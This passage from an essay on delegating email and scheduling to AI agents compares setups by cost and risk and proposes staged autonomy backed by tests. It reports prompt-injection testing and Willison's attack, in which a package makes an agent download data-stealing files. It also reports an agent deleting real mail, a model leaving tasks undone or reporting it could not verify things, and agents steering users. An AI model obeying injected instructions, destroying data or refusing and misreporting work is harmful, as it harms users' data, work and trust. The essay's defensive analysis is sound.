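| Time saved each day | 20 minutes (assumed) | 45 minutes (partly assumed) | 50 minutes (partly assumed) | Up to 60 minutes, minus time spent repairing errors (assumed) |
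| Interruptions each day | None | 10 drafts to review (assumed) | 3 drafts to review (assumed) | None until something goes wrong |
| Worst plausible loss | A missed deadline after a wrong summary | A private fact in a reply that the translator approved without reading | Several wrong appointments with known clients | The whole mailbox in a stranger's hands, or hundreds of messages in the translator's name |
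| Data kept | The conversation | Drafts and the preferences the translator typed | Also a log of each run, and notes with a source and an expiry date | Everything, including guesses about clients, with no expiry date |
| Monthly cost | $31 | $33 | $64 | At least $112 |

The time estimates assume that each task takes six minutes by hand, or four if an assistant finds the relevant information. Each draft takes 33 seconds to review, the median in Hossain and colleagues' study for the screen organised around consequences, and an assumed minute to edit. In the third version, seven of the ten replies fit the fixed forms, and the translator spends five minutes a day reading the log.

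The costs use the list prices and workloads from the earlier bill. The first two versions run only when there is a task, so they need no heartbeats. The third is the cheaper setup from that bill. The fourth keeps a computer running all month and has no automatic checks. It will cost more if it finds extra work for itself.

On these assumptions, the translator gets three-quarters of the possible time saving without letting the assistant send anything. Automatic sending saves only five more minutes a day. Its main benefit is that the museum receives an answer at midnight.

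An office with 100 such messages a day would spend over two and a half hours reviewing drafts. Allowing some automatic sending within set limits would save about an hour and 45 minutes of that time, so the office has a much better reason than the translator to allow it.

### Whether better models will ease the trade-off

Companies that sell agents expect their products to become cheaper and safer as the technology improves. OpenAI's Adam Fry predicted in November that costs would fall rapidly even as models improved. When dots reached the cheaper plan a month later, his colleague Samir Ahmed credited gains in "capability and token efficiency", Forlini reports.

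The evidence on security is also encouraging. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.4%. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way, the upper limit is closer to 4%.

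Willison hopes Anthropic is right but wants independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package tells the agent to download files before running a test, and the program that downloads them steals the user's data. Each step looks like normal work, and he does not see how auto mode could stop it.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices adjusted for model quality had roughly halved in a year, but that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol costs one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the company's own everyday tasks. Both findings can be true, since Zhu covers the whole market and OpenAI compares only two of its own models. Buyers should therefore measure the cost of the tasks they delegate.

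A safer model may also complete fewer tasks. Yang, Proehl and colleagues call GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's most aligned model at the time, but it more often left a required action undone or reported that it could not find or verify something. Some of these failures may be sensible caution, but they still leave the user with unfinished tasks.

### Whether deep access is unsafe by design

Critics doubt that better models will solve a problem that begins with the access agents are given. Privacy International argues that assistants become more useful as they get more data, which tempts companies to weaken data controls. It criticizes OpenAI for leaving the resulting trade-offs to users. Trend Micro adds that some tasks, perhaps including financial transactions, may be too risky to delegate.

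In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) also warn of a conflict of interest. The company that builds a shopping agent may profit from steering users towards certain products, and users never see the options the agent rejected. The paper proposes a legal duty for developers and deployers to act in users' best interests, especially in fields such as health and finance. This duty would address deliberate steering, but it is less clear how it would apply to the bias that Mireshghallah found, which nobody had asked for.

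The best answer to the critics is that people will still want a capable assistant if a company refuses to offer one. Someone who cannot buy a supervised agent can install OpenClaw, which does not require approval for any action. People also give human assistants access to their mail, but this comparison supports limited delegation more than full access, because a human assistant does not read thousands of messages in a minute or obey instructions hidden in a newsletter.

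### Earning autonomy in stages

A third approach is to start with little autonomy and extend it as the agent proves reliable, which some people told the ICO they would prefer. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, so a company need not offer the maximum from the start. OpenAI released dots to its most expensive plan first and worked with those users to make the dots more reliable, but this staged the number of users rather than what each dot could do.

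The main objection is that good behaviour in easy conditions proves little. Summer Yue's agent worked well for weeks on a test inbox before it deleted mail from the real one. An attacker may also wait until the agent has more power. Promotion should therefore depend on tests as well as a clean record, and should cover one type of action at a time. Before the assistant may confirm calls by itself, for example, it should pass four tests:

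- **Record:** The translator reviews 300 consecutive confirmations and finds none that would have caused harm. The true rate of harmful ones is then probably below 1%, because the upper limit after *n* successes without a failure is about 3 divided by *n*.
- **Limits:** A tester replaces the model with a script that requests every forbidden action, and the runtime refuses them all. This shows what would happen if an attacker had full control of the model.
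- **Memory:** A test email plants a false preference. The assistant either does not act on it in later sessions or asks the translator first.
- **Recovery:** The translator stops the assistant from a phone, then uses the log to find and reverse a night's changes.

The first test also shows which actions should never become automatic. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for confirming calls, where an apology is enough to make up for a mistake. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without an error, or 300 days at ten a day. Even that level of assurance is too low for sending a home address or changing bank details, so those actions should always need approval.

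The translator should be much quicker to reduce the agent's autonomy than to increase it. One action outside the limits, or one change that the translator cannot explain from the log, is enough reason to return to drafts. The translator should also return to drafts if they have stopped reading the log, because the time estimate and the safety of the third version both depend on their reading it. A new model, tool or memory system makes the old record unreliable, so the tests have to start again.

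Users of hosted agents cannot always do this. Since OpenAI introduced its router in November, different models may handle different tasks for the same dot. The provider would have to repeat the tests for each model and publish the results. Until it does, the translator can limit the dot to drafts, which takes about five minutes a day.
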